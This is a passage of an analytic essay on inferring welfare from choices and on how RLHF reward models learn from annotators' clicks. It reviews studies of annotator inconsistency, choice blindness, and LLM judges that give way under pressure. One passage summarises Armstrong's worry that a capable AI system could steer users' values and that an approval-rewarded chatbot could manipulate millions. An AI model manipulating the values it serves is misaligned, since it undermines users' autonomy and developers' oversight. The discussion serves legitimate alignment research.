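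A second choice between the same jobs, in a different setting, would help tell a fixed weight from leeway. With a fixed weight and no mistakes, Ruth would choose the same job both times. If each setting picked a new weight at random, she would choose the same job only about half the time. Choosing the same job again would therefore favour a fixed weight by two to one, and switching would rule it out. Mistakes weaken this evidence. If Ruth chose wrongly one time in ten, she would switch in 18% of pairs even with a fixed weight, so a switch would favour leeway by less than three to one. People also rarely get to make the same career decision twice, and when they do, they remember what they chose before.

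The hospital accounts job scores 3 for family and 5 for usefulness, and the vaccination programme scores higher on both, with 4 and 8. If Ruth turned down the programme for the accounts job, no weighting of the two values could explain her choice. She might have made a mistake, such as misreading how far away the hospital was. Or she might care about something that isn't in the model, such as working with her oldest friend.

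An economist can explain any choice by adding a value to his model. He could decide that Ruth has a taste for accounts, for example, and her choice would fit. But if he does this every time, none of her choices can count as a mistake, and saying that she chose what she values means only that she chose it.

### Never chosen when the other is available

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options when a person's choices conflict. In Bernheim's later wording, quoted by Fumagalli (2025) in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, one option is "unambiguously superior" to another if and only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Sometimes her choice between two options changes with *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect her behaviour but not her welfare. It is then indeterminate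 which option is better for her, unless some of her choices were demonstrable mistakes.

Imagine that Ruth's friend could see what she would choose in many different settings, with weights from across her range.

| Jobs on offer | What she chooses | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| School or vaccination programme | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Indeterminate |
| School or accounts | Always the school | School better |
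| Programme or accounts | Always the programme | Programme better |
| School with or without an extra week of holiday | Always with | Extra week better |
| School with the extra week, or programme | Sometimes one, sometimes the other | Indeterminate |

These results match those from the model with a range of weights, but her friend didn't need to know the weights or even which values she was weighing. As in the small-improvement test, the last two rows show that the school and the programme aren't equally good.

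The rule covers every choice a person would make, so a single choice can refute a ranking but can't establish one. Ruth's signature shows that the programme isn't unambiguously better than the school. To conclude that the school is better, her friend would need to be confident that she would never take the programme when the school was available.

Ruth's friend could easily become confident too soon. If he only ever sees her after weekends with her parents, she may choose the school every time, and he would wrongly conclude that it was better for her. His conclusion also depends on which jobs are on offer. The clinic's compromise job, whose total is $5 + w$, never comes first when the school and the programme are also available, so he would rank it below both. But Ruth would choose the clinic over the school at any weight below 0.5 if only those two were on offer. To rank the jobs correctly,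 he would need to know what she would choose from each pair.

The rule can also leave too many options unranked. Suppose that one evening, after an irritating call from the head teacher, Ruth picks the accounts job over the school. The school is then no longer unambiguously better, even if she has picked it on a hundred other evenings. Fumagalli notes that Bernheim concedes his approach "may not be very discerning" where inconsistent choices are widespread.

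Excluding mistakes helps with only some of these cases. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of her options conflicted with the information available to her, and she would otherwise have chosen differently. If Ruth thought the hospital was ten minutes away when the offer letter said an hour, her friend can disregard her choice. Her irritation doesn't make the choice a mistake, because she knew what both jobs were like.

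A lapse in weighing doesn't disqualify a choice either. If Ruth's values fix the weight at 0.6, but she chooses the programme because she has forgotten how much evenings at home mean to her, she still hasn't misdescribed either job. Her choice therefore counts, and the comparison between the jobs becomes indeterminate. The rule gives the same result whether her values leave the question open or she sometimes loses sight of the answer. That is sensible, because choices can't settle which of these is true, but it means that an "indeterminate" result doesn't prove her values leave the question open.

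An indeterminate ranking can still be useful. Fumagalli points out that when people's willingness to pay varies with how a question is framed, economists can report a minimum and a maximum. For example, if households would pay between $20 and $60 for a cleaner river, depending on how a researcher asks, a clean-up that costs each household $15 is worth it and one that costs $80 isn't. If it costs $40, the council has to decide on other grounds. Thoma mentions default options in pension plans as a real case where the approach still yields recommendations.

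### Choices as evidence of what is good for someone

In a 2009 article that Fumagalli discusses, Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, but that satisfying a preference isn't what makes someone better off. They think this evidence is reliable only when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Someone who prefers a medicine because she wrongly thinks it will cure her doesn't benefit from getting it.

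In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch says Hausman's version of the view assumes that people have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what contributes to their well-being, and aim at their own well-being when they choose.

Ruth may not meet the last of these. If she took the vaccination programme, it would be largely for the sake of children she had never met. She might end up exhausted and missing her family, yet never regret it. Her choice would then be good evidence of what she valued but not of what was good for her. Thoma sets such cases aside and considers only choices that affect only the chooser. Arguments about welfare therefore apply to Ruth's choice of job only if "better for her" means better by her own values, including her concern for other people.

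Even if she met all three conditions, her choice would still be limited evidence. If her judgment is perfect and her values permit either job, she will never take a job that her values exclude. Choosing the school therefore shows that it isn't worse than the programme, but not that it is better, because she could have chosen the programme with equally good judgment.

Fumagalli, drawing on an article by Sarch (2015), also objects that it is hard to know whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without relying on a particular theory of welfare. To check whether Ruth is a good judge of her own good, her friend needs some idea of what her good is. If it is pleasure, he could find out whether people who chose as she did are enjoying their lives, but that wouldn't be enough if her good is achieving worthwhile things.

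Hausman replies that we already know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make lives go better, and that we can use this everyday knowledge without a finished theory. This reply is somewhat persuasive, since people measured temperature with thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat.

But measures of welfare are most useful when they agree. Hersch points out that the same everyday knowledge supports other measures, such as how happy people say they are, and that these sometimes favour different policies. Suppose that staff at the vaccination programme keep turning down easier jobs but report being less happy than staff at the school. Hausman's view treats both facts as evidence but offers no way to decide which matters more. Hausman also accepts that people often don't meet all of his conditions. These criticisms make his view much less helpful for decisions like Ruth's,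 though it still works for simple cases, such as choosing the cheaper of two identical train tickets.

### Joe in the cafeteria

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have had without her mistakes, and use those, rather than her actual choices, to measure her welfare. Critics call this *preference purification*.

The standard example comes from *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book about how the arrangement of options affects people's choices. In DesRoches's version, a man called Joe has enough money at a cafeteria for either a slice of cake or a piece of fruit, and he is more likely to take the cake if the cafeteria displays it prominently. Hausman asks readers to imagine that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. In that case, Joe seems to have a true preference for fruit, even on days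 when he takes the cake.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) disagree. Joe may also think that life's small pleasures matter and that there is a time to be spontaneous. He attends to the cake in the cafeteria and to his waistline in front of a mirror. To call fruit his true preference, an economist has to show that Joe reasoned badly in the cafeteria and well at the mirror. But the mirror, too, draws his attention to some of his concerns at the expense of others.

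Infante and his colleagues argue that preference purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, who has consistent preferences but lives inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They see "no general reason" to think that such agents exist. Thoma agrees, and adds an awkward consequence of assuming that they do. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats at the same rent, a small one near work and a large one near the countryside. She picks the small one after a tiresome commute, and the large one when the estate agent's walls are covered with pictures of nature. If she had an inner agent with a settled ranking, she acted against her own better judgment on at least one of those days. People sometimes do that, but it is an odd way to describe someone who hasn't decided how much commuting she would put up with for a larger flat near the countryside.

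Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people, rather than try to reconstruct people's preferences. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2022) explains that on this view it is good for people to have a wide range of options, whether or not their choices reveal stable preferences. The approach suits Ruth rather well, because she is better off with offers from both the school and the vaccination programme than from the school alone, and nobody has to work out which she prefers.

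Sugden's test can compare two sets of options only when one contains every option in the other and at least one more. If a new policy created the vaccination job but abolished the school job, the test couldn't rank the situations before and after it. Counting options wouldn't help much, because two almost identical accounts jobs add less to Ruth's opportunities than one accounts job and one teaching job. Fumagalli argues that it is hard to say how much variety a set of options offers without considering what the people involved prefer, and Sugden wants to avoid relying on preferences.

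In his 2025 article, Fumagalli defends a view based on *informed preferences*, the ones people can form with accurate information and considered judgment. He distinguishes these from *ideal preferences*, which people would have only with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Informed preferences need not be fully informed or perfectly consistent.

Fumagalli thinks this view withstands the objection to inner rational agents. Its conditions apply to the preferences themselves and not to the process that produced them, so economists can check whether a preference is informed and consistent without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside the person. He uses Bernheim and Rangel's approach as an example, since it doesn't define mistakes as departures from hidden preferences. Economists can also use evidence other than choices. For example, they can track people's eyes to see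 whether they looked at an option, or ask factual questions to see whether they understood it.

The defence seems right that we don't need to assume an inner agent. If Joe takes the cake because he thinks it is sugar-free, we can say that he would prefer the fruit if he knew about the sugar. But the defence is less helpful in the original dispute, where Joe knows what is in the cake. He has no false belief to correct, and either choice could express a considered judgment about health and pleasure.

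Requiring consistency doesn't always settle the matter either. Fumagalli cites experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed them, which suggests that they accept transitivity as a standard. But they still have to decide which choice to revise. Thoma gives an example with three more flats:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | Small | Medium | Close |
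| Flat 2 | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat 3 | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who compares the flats in pairs, and prefers whichever has more advantages, will prefer flat 2 to flat 1, flat 3 to flat 2, and flat 1 to flat 3. She can make her preferences transitive by reversing any one of the three. Flat 1 comes out on top if she reverses the first, flat 2 if she reverses the second, and flat 3 if she reverses the third. So requiring her preferences to be transitive doesn't rule out any of the flats as her top choice.

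Fumagalli accepts that his conditions may narrow down the possible preferences without identifying a single one, but he thinks critics exaggerate how much ambiguity remains. He may be right about most purchases. Ruth's choice is harder because both of her permissible rankings are transitive, and she could reach either with accurate information about the jobs.

### The precision fallacy

Even if a rational person would have complete, transitive and stable preferences, it doesn't follow that economists can measure anyone's welfare precisely by using the preferences she ought to have. Thoma calls this mistaken inference the *precision fallacy*. Rationality may require Ruth to settle on one ranking of the jobs without requiring any particular ranking. Until she settles on one, it may be indeterminate which job is better by her own standards.

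A law might require parents to name a child within six weeks of its birth. If a registrar can't wait any longer and writes down "Peter", he hasn't discovered the child's name. He might know that the parents want something short and traditional, and "Peter" might suit them well, but so would "John".

Thoma finds three sources of this indeterminacy. One is that people's desires may be vague, like a desire for a flat with tasteful fixtures. Another is that people may have clear desires but no settled way of weighing them against each other, which is Ruth's main difficulty.

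The remaining source is risk. In a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, with the sums adjusted for inflation, people face two choices:

- They can have €250 million for certain, or they can take a gamble that pays the same sum 89% of the time, €1.25 billion 10% of the time, and nothing in the remaining 1% of cases.
- They can have an 11% chance of €250 million, or they can have a 10% chance of €1.25 billion.

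Many people take the certain sum in the first case and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. According to standard theory, nobody who cares only about money should combine these choices. In each case, the two options have the same result 89% of the time (€250 million in the first and nothing in the second), so only the remaining 11% should matter, and that part is identical in both cases. To be consistent, a person can either become more cautious and switch to the 11% chance of €250 million in the second case, or become bolder and take the gamble in the first. Thoma hypothesizes that often no psychological fact about the person determines which would better reflect her attitude to risk. Thoma doesn't test this, and doing so would be difficult, because the person's choices would look much the same if she did have a settled attitude that she sometimes failed to follow.

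Settling on a ranking may not remove the indeterminacy. Ruth might refine her values, so that from now on family counts for at least 5/9. Or she might just pick the school and stick with it to avoid losing out by going back and forth, while her values remain as vague as before. Her choice alone doesn't show which she has done. In the second case, Thoma argues, it could still be indeterminate which job was better for her.

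The fallacy matters most when someone acts on the measurements. An adviser who calculated that Ruth's weight on family was 0.6 would treat the vaccination programme as a mistake and might try to steer her away from it, even though taking it would betray none of her values. His own values are also likely to affect the figure he calculates. Thoma suspects this happens in practice. Writers on nudging tend to assume that people really want the healthier option, and some methods for correcting people's choices under risk assume that they ought to be neutral about risk.

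She doesn't object to favouring health as such. Economists could use a measure of welfare that allows for indeterminate rankings, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or fill the gaps with other values, such as public health. If they fill the gaps, they should say so and put the decision under democratic control, because they are no longer only deferring to what people want.

Fumagalli mentions indeterminacy as a difficulty for measures based on desires, since vague desires can leave it open how well off someone is. But whether that is a defect depends on the person. If Ruth's values favour one job, a measure that gives no answer has missed something, but if they don't, any answer it gives is wrong, even if a policymaker would find it convenient.

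### Can values settle what preferences can't?

If Ruth's preference between the jobs changes from day to day and her values don't, her values might seem to be the better guide. According to Hersch, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius think public policy should promote people's *personal welfare values*, meaning the values that concern a person's own welfare, because these are more robust than preferences. They admit that this won't always lead to what is good for people, but believe policymakers have no better guide to it than people's own ideas of a good life.

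Values are steadier than preferences partly because they are less specific. Ruth always values both family and useful work, but the two favour different jobs. Her values would give a policymaker a more reliable starting point than her preference on a particular day, though he still couldn't use them to rank the school above the programme.

It is also unclear which of her values concern her own welfare. She wants evenings with her children both because she enjoys them and because she thinks they are good for the children. Hersch argues that no one can separate personal welfare values from other values without relying on a theory of welfare, which Haybron and Tiberius hoped to avoid doing. He accepts that the problem disappears if policymakers stick to matters on which many people's values and all the major theories agree. Better treatment for a painful disease would probably qualify, but a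 choice between earlier buses home for parents and longer opening hours at a clinic might not, since residents could care about both.

As a compromise between theories, Hersch proposes that well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences that are of real things and that the person approves of. This excludes the pleasures of someone who has been deceived about her whole life. But Ruth's evenings at home and her days at the vaccination programme could both count, since both could be real and she would approve of both.

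DesRoches thinks a person has a *values-based preference* when they choose in line with a plan that rests on a value they are committed to. The commitment has to be stable, involve their feelings, and be one they think they have good reason to hold. Suppose Joe is committed to his health in this way, and will choose between cake and fruit at 100 meals. If he eats fruit at 99 of them and cake at one, his diet is presumably healthy, so his plan can include what DesRoches calls a "budget" for cake. The size of the budget is vague, since it would be strange if 51 pieces of fruit made a healthy diet and 49 didn't.

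An observer who sees Joe take one slice of cake learns almost nothing about whether he values his health. She would have learned little more if he had taken fruit instead.

Joe's value can still rule out a series of choices even if he prefers each one at the time. Suppose that at each of 100 meals, he would like cake this time and fruit every other time. If he always follows that preference, he will eat 100 slices of cake. But at every meal, and at every moment in between, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. So he has gone wrong by his own standards, although perhaps no particular slice was the mistake. A record of his choices would show a consistent preference for cake.

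DesRoches's solution is for Joe to be *resolute*, which means choosing a plan in advance and keeping to it when he is tempted. Joe could instead outwit himself, for instance by drinking a litre of water before lunch to reduce his cravings, but then he would have to put up with the discomfort. A resolute Joe may still depart from his plan at a friend's wedding if his desire for cake is so strong that he would be willing to give in to every desire of equal strength. DesRoches also allows Joe to reconsider his commitment and give it up.

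Joe's commitment to health doesn't settle how much cake he should plan for, though. Ten slices in 100 meals might be as compatible with his health as five. DesRoches has Joe use a utility function to compare the results of different plans, but that assumes a precise ranking, which his commitment doesn't provide. DesRoches acknowledges that an economist who knew about Joe's commitment would still have to decide at which meals, if any, to steer him towards the fruit.

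Broad values are more decisive when they all favour the same option. Suppose Ruth usually chooses the vaccination programme over the accounts job, but once chose the accounts job because the interviewer was charming. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, neither job is unambiguously better, because she knew all the relevant facts when she chose the accounts job. But the programme is better for both family and useful work, so her values favour it however she weighs them. Similarly, DesRoches reports that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden think it reasonable to assume that people who pay more than they need to for the same product, because the tariffs are confusing, would prefer to pay less.

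Ruth's friend could therefore use her values to correct a stray choice without knowing how she weighs them. But he must know all of her values, and the only practical way to find out what they are is to ask her about the interview. She may admit that she was flattered. Or she may say that she has been lonely at work for years and that the people in the accounts department seemed like good company, in which case his list of her values was incomplete.

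## What happens when AI systems are trained on single human judgments?

Ruth's friend had to work out her values from one signature. Developers of AI systems have far more choices to learn from, but each is just as brief and usually comes without an explanation. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to say when her mother, who has dementia, asks when her dead husband will be home. In answer A, the chatbot advises her to break the news gently every time. In answer B, it advises her to talk about him without mentioning his death. An annotator, someone paid to compare such answers, clicks on the one she thinks is better and goes on to the next pair. If she values both honesty and kindness, either choice may be consistent with her values.

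### From clicks to a score

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns these clicks into a single score for each answer. Developers use the annotators' choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score $r$. They usually assume that the chance of someone choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

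Developers adjust the reward model until it predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible, and then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that this procedure treats judgments from different people and settings as interchangeable, so one judgment for each pair of answers seems to be enough.

If annotators choose answers like A 75% of the time, the formula puts A's score about 1.1 above B's. Very different groups of annotators could produce that gap. Three-quarters of them might be convinced that a daughter should tell the truth, and the rest that she shouldn't. Or half might be convinced that she should, while the others find both answers acceptable and choose at random. A chatbot that only maximised the score would give every daughter answer A in both cases.

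The formula can also misdescribe one person with leeway. Suppose Ruth's weight on family varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.7. She then picks the school over the vaccination programme 48% of the time, and the school with an extra week of holiday over the programme 58% of the time. Scores that match both figures put the school with the extra week only 0.39 above the school without it, so the formula predicts that she would take the extra week 60% of the time, when in fact she would always take it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such models "noisily rational" because the models assume that people have a ranking and depart from it by chance. A model like this treats Ruth's changes of mind as random error, so it predicts the same error when she compares two versions of the same job.

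Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that researchers seldom discuss assumptions like these. They read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences to stand in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They also classed 53% as treating values as static, but that figure is unreliable because their annotators agreed on the question only 51% of the time.

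Some of the other figures are less surprising given how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. They started from four well-known papers, including the ones that established RLHF, and collected papers that cited them. Work that builds on RLHF will naturally use preferences and rewards. The missing definitions are harder to excuse, since all 94 papers were supposed to be about values.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

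A developer might not need a definition of values if the clicks reliably recorded what people prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't, and distinguish four kinds of response:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference*, as before, is one that she forms while answering.
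- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions, or from careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* reflects her values or tastes, though she may not have fully worked it out.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgments in two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated answers from AI systems, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, as they did for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

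Some items in PRISM were identical, and annotators did not always rate them the same way. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the greeting ratings as a non-attitude and the Kanye West ratings as a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

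Of the 44 inconsistent cases with identical content, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The 44 cases include only ratings that had already conflicted, so these figures don't show that most annotations are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but this partly reflects their method, since they identify non-attitudes partly by the lack of anything in the content to have a preference about.

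Leeway is most likely to exist in the constructed preferences. If an annotator cares about both fairness and frankness, her values may not determine how much a chatbot should say about Kanye West. But she may just have forgotten one of those values when she gave her second rating, as in the earlier experiments.

Other conflicts probably come from a lack of knowledge rather than from values. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave zero to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might take the second for a question about efficiency. A sentence of explanation could correct that.

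Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variation in an annotator's choices can be informative. If she chooses A over B in 75% of settings, she may have a real but weak preference, and they think developers can defend training on it. They don't think developers can defend training on her choices if she has no preference, or if her choices depend on things the system shouldn't learn from, such as the wording or which answer comes first.

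This is a sensible way to treat a weak preference, but "weak" can be misleading if the annotator has leeway. Suppose she picks the truthful answer about the dead husband whenever she is thinking about honesty, and the other answer when she is thinking about grief. Her 75% then measures how often she thinks of honesty first, not how much better the truthful answer is by her values, which may not rank the two at all.

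If developers left out inconsistent annotators, the results would change considerably. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts would be better. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will be strict and consistent, because her ratings have little room to vary. Filtering would also remove people whose values leave a question open and keep those with firm views, and a chatbot trained on the remaining judgments might refuse more requests than most people want. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

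### Swapping people's choices

Wu tested how firmly people hold such preferences by secretly reversing them. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

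People failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But that example is not typical. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the answer that Wu had swapped in. Another 34.5% mentioned things from the person's original choice, and 35.5% were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it." Many participants therefore remembered something of their original choice, even though they didn't object. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. AI systems did the initial coding of the explanations,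 and Wu notes that checks by human coders would strengthen the results.

An annotator who doesn't notice that her choice was swapped may still have had a preference when she clicked. A diner who ordered soup may eat the salad the waiter brings by mistake, and say good things about it, because she doesn't care enough to complain. In ordinary annotation, the computer would also have recorded the annotator's original click, and annotators often don't have to explain their choices.

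Wu's participants agreed with the choices already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So for many of these pairs, the recorded choice did not reliably predict what another person would choose. The annotators may have had different values, but each of them may also have been able to reasonably pick either answer.

Developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human annotators, so Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. After a model had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91% of the time.

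Many of the models avoided the calm trick because they could reread their reasons in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, four became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of false descriptions to 52%. But six models still caught nearly all the false descriptions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Either way, a judge that changes its answer under pressure doesn't solve the problem of annotators whose answers depend on how the question is asked.

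The remaining experiment measured the damage from wrong labels. Wu took 160,800 pairs from a dataset published by Anthropic, reversed some of the recorded choices, and trained small reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for the smaller of two models, while the larger model's gap halved when 33% were reversed.

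Developers normally test a reward model by how often it ranks a new pair the way annotators did, which would hardly have revealed this. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs did much more damage than reversing the clearest 30%.

Close pairs are also where we would expect annotators to have leeway, but leeway does less harm than this test suggests. People who could accept either answer would at worst choose at random, which reverses the labels on about half of the close pairs, whereas Wu reversed them all. The experiment shows the effect of wrong labels, but when annotators have leeway, the label may be acceptable, and the mistake is to conclude that the other answer was worse.

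### The value behind the choices

A system might still do well with incomplete data if it could infer the values behind people's choices. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that inferred that she wants to be informed would recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that inferred that she prefers family doctors would recommend only family doctors.

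*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on cases like this. A model read 5, 20 or 40 examples in which someone chose between two AI tools. The preferred tool always combined the same value with the same superficial feature. For example, it avoided harm and had a formal style, while the rejected tool served justice and was informal. The model then had to predict whether the person would choose an informal tool that avoided harm or a formal one that served justice.

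On average, the models predicted a choice in line with the value 30% of the time, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate was highest for tradition, at 51%.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a prediction based on style isn't strictly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case, since values and superficial features rarely go together so perfectly in real life. The models also learned from examples in a prompt rather than from training, and newer models have since replaced them.

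The follow-up results are harder to dismiss. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average only from 30% to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they then discussed the superficial features more. Yet they did well at matching tools to values when the question named the values, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value explains a set of choices. People who knew the value predicted the matching choice in 91% of trials, but this was an easier task than the one the models failed.

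Even a model with a perfect score couldn't identify which of Ruth's choices her values required. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't expect a good model to score 100%, because they accept that values don't always determine what people choose.

### Who fills the gaps?

If people's values leave a question open, a system that has to maximise something will still need an answer from somewhere. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses this danger in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. He begins with the survey about Communist reporters, in which the order of the questions changed many people's answers. He thinks most respondents were mildly attached to both press freedom and their country, and that it is a mistake to ask which answer showed their real values.

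His argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. People's values don't settle many questions, especially ones they have never considered.
2. When they do reach a view, it depends partly on accidents, such as which moral principle a new issue first brings to mind.
3. A sufficiently capable AI system could arrange those accidents, and so influence the values it is supposed to serve.
4. If the system ignored everything that depends on such accidents, people's values would often be too incomplete to tell it what to do.

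The surgeon who steered his patients by always beginning with the tumour shows why the third step is a serious worry. A chatbot rewarded for people's approval could similarly steer millions of users, and they might all be sincerely satisfied.

The fourth step is less convincing as a general claim. An assistant can rule out Ruth's accounts job and leave the choice between the remaining jobs to her. It needs a complete ranking only if it has to choose for her. But some systems do have to choose. A chatbot replying to the daughter must put something in its first sentence, which may influence what she does.

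Armstrong concludes that there will be several safe ways to complete people's values, and that choosing among them is itself a value judgment. As an example, he asks whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values, and answers, "do you want it to?" A developer who goes by sober judgments is deciding which of a person's attitudes should count. That may be the right decision, but the developer can't claim that it came from the data alone.

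### Asking about values directly

One response is to ask people for their values instead of inferring them from clicks. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, did this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about how an AI system should reply to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to when making the choice and summarised the answer on a *values card*.

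Each card lists what a person attends to, like the policies of attention Edelman described earlier, so "honesty" becomes several cards. On one, a person pays attention to how strong her evidence is and admits what she doesn't know.

Participants then compared cards for a given situation and said which was wiser. A card counts as wiser than another if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it balances the other's concern with something else. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these judgments into a *moral graph*, a network with links from less wise cards to wiser ones. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair.

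This method collects reasons, which a click doesn't provide, and can record that different values suit different situations. It removes some apparent leeway by making people's values more exact, but the cards are still broad. One card's criterion is whether a reply encourages the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. A reply could do that by asking her questions, listing her options or suggesting someone she could talk to, and the card doesn't rank these approaches.

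The comparisons can also force an answer where there is none. If the daughter with the dying-husband question got advice from people who favour honesty and people who favour kindness, each side might think the two cards differ but neither is wiser. If participants can decline to choose, a graph has an advantage over a single score because it can leave the two cards unlinked. A chatbot that uses the graph will still need a rule for such pairs. Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a system on the graph to later work.

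Participants said they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them. That is a good reason to hold the interviews, but it also suggests that the interviewer helped build their answers. The interviewer is a language model, so its questions could push thousands of people in the same direction. Those people would probably still approve of the cards they ended up with, so the 89% figure doesn't rule this out.

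*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further by proposing *thick models of value*. These would record why someone holds a value, how it supports other values and which social practices give it meaning. They would also distinguish values from passing fashions, addictions and slogans. The proposal is partly a reaction to developers who give AI systems written principles, such as "be helpful", without explaining what they require.

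Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues observe that a system told to be helpful might give the answers so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They consider this variation a failure because nobody can predict which the system will do.

A thicker account of helpfulness could well rule out giving the student the answers, since passing an exam dishonestly defeats the purpose of taking it. It is less clear why the account must also decide between refusing and explaining, since two good teachers might choose differently and both be helpful. A developer may still want one predictable policy, as a school does when it sets a rule about calculators, but should then present it as a policy rather than as part of what "helpful" means.

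So thick models could reduce leeway where a value turns out to be more definite than its name, and show which leeway remains. Nobody yet knows how well they would do this in practice. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with their approach.

### Leaving room for choice

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model deliberation in a way that separates people's values from how they trade those values off. They think that learning a reward from people's choices suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. For broader uses, they propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant instead of maximising what its user seems to prefer.

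This fits leeway rather well. A good assistant can help Ruth without knowing which job is better for her. It can check the salaries, point out that the hospital is an hour away, and ask whether she has thought about the school holidays. But "a good assistant" is also a broad idea. It doesn't settle how hard the assistant should press Ruth about something she seems to have overlooked, and the people negotiating the standard may have to decide that without a shared value that requires a particular answer.

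They also suggest replacing the single score with several, one for each value, or with a range. Either would let a system represent Ruth as having no preference between the school and the programme while still preferring the longer holiday. The range would need care, because separate ranges for each job, like Gert's, don't record which totals come from the same weight.

Ruth Chang makes a related proposal in a 2025 draft on AI design. She objects to systems that can only represent one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She thinks they should also recognise when options are on a par, and then bring in a person, who can commit to one. For the daughter, this would mean a chatbot that explained both approaches and asked her which she could live with.

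Chang's proposal gives leeway more weight than the others do, and it works whether we call the options on a par or say that "better" is vague. But it is hard to identify the cases it applies to. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the answers might be on a par, equally good, or impossible to judge without more facts. It also matters who makes the commitment. An annotator who clicks on the truthful answer hasn't committed the daughter to anything, and neither has the developer. Yet a system that consulted its users about everything would exhaust them, since most people don't want to deliberate over which of two equally good synonyms it puts in an e-mail.

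### The case for preference data

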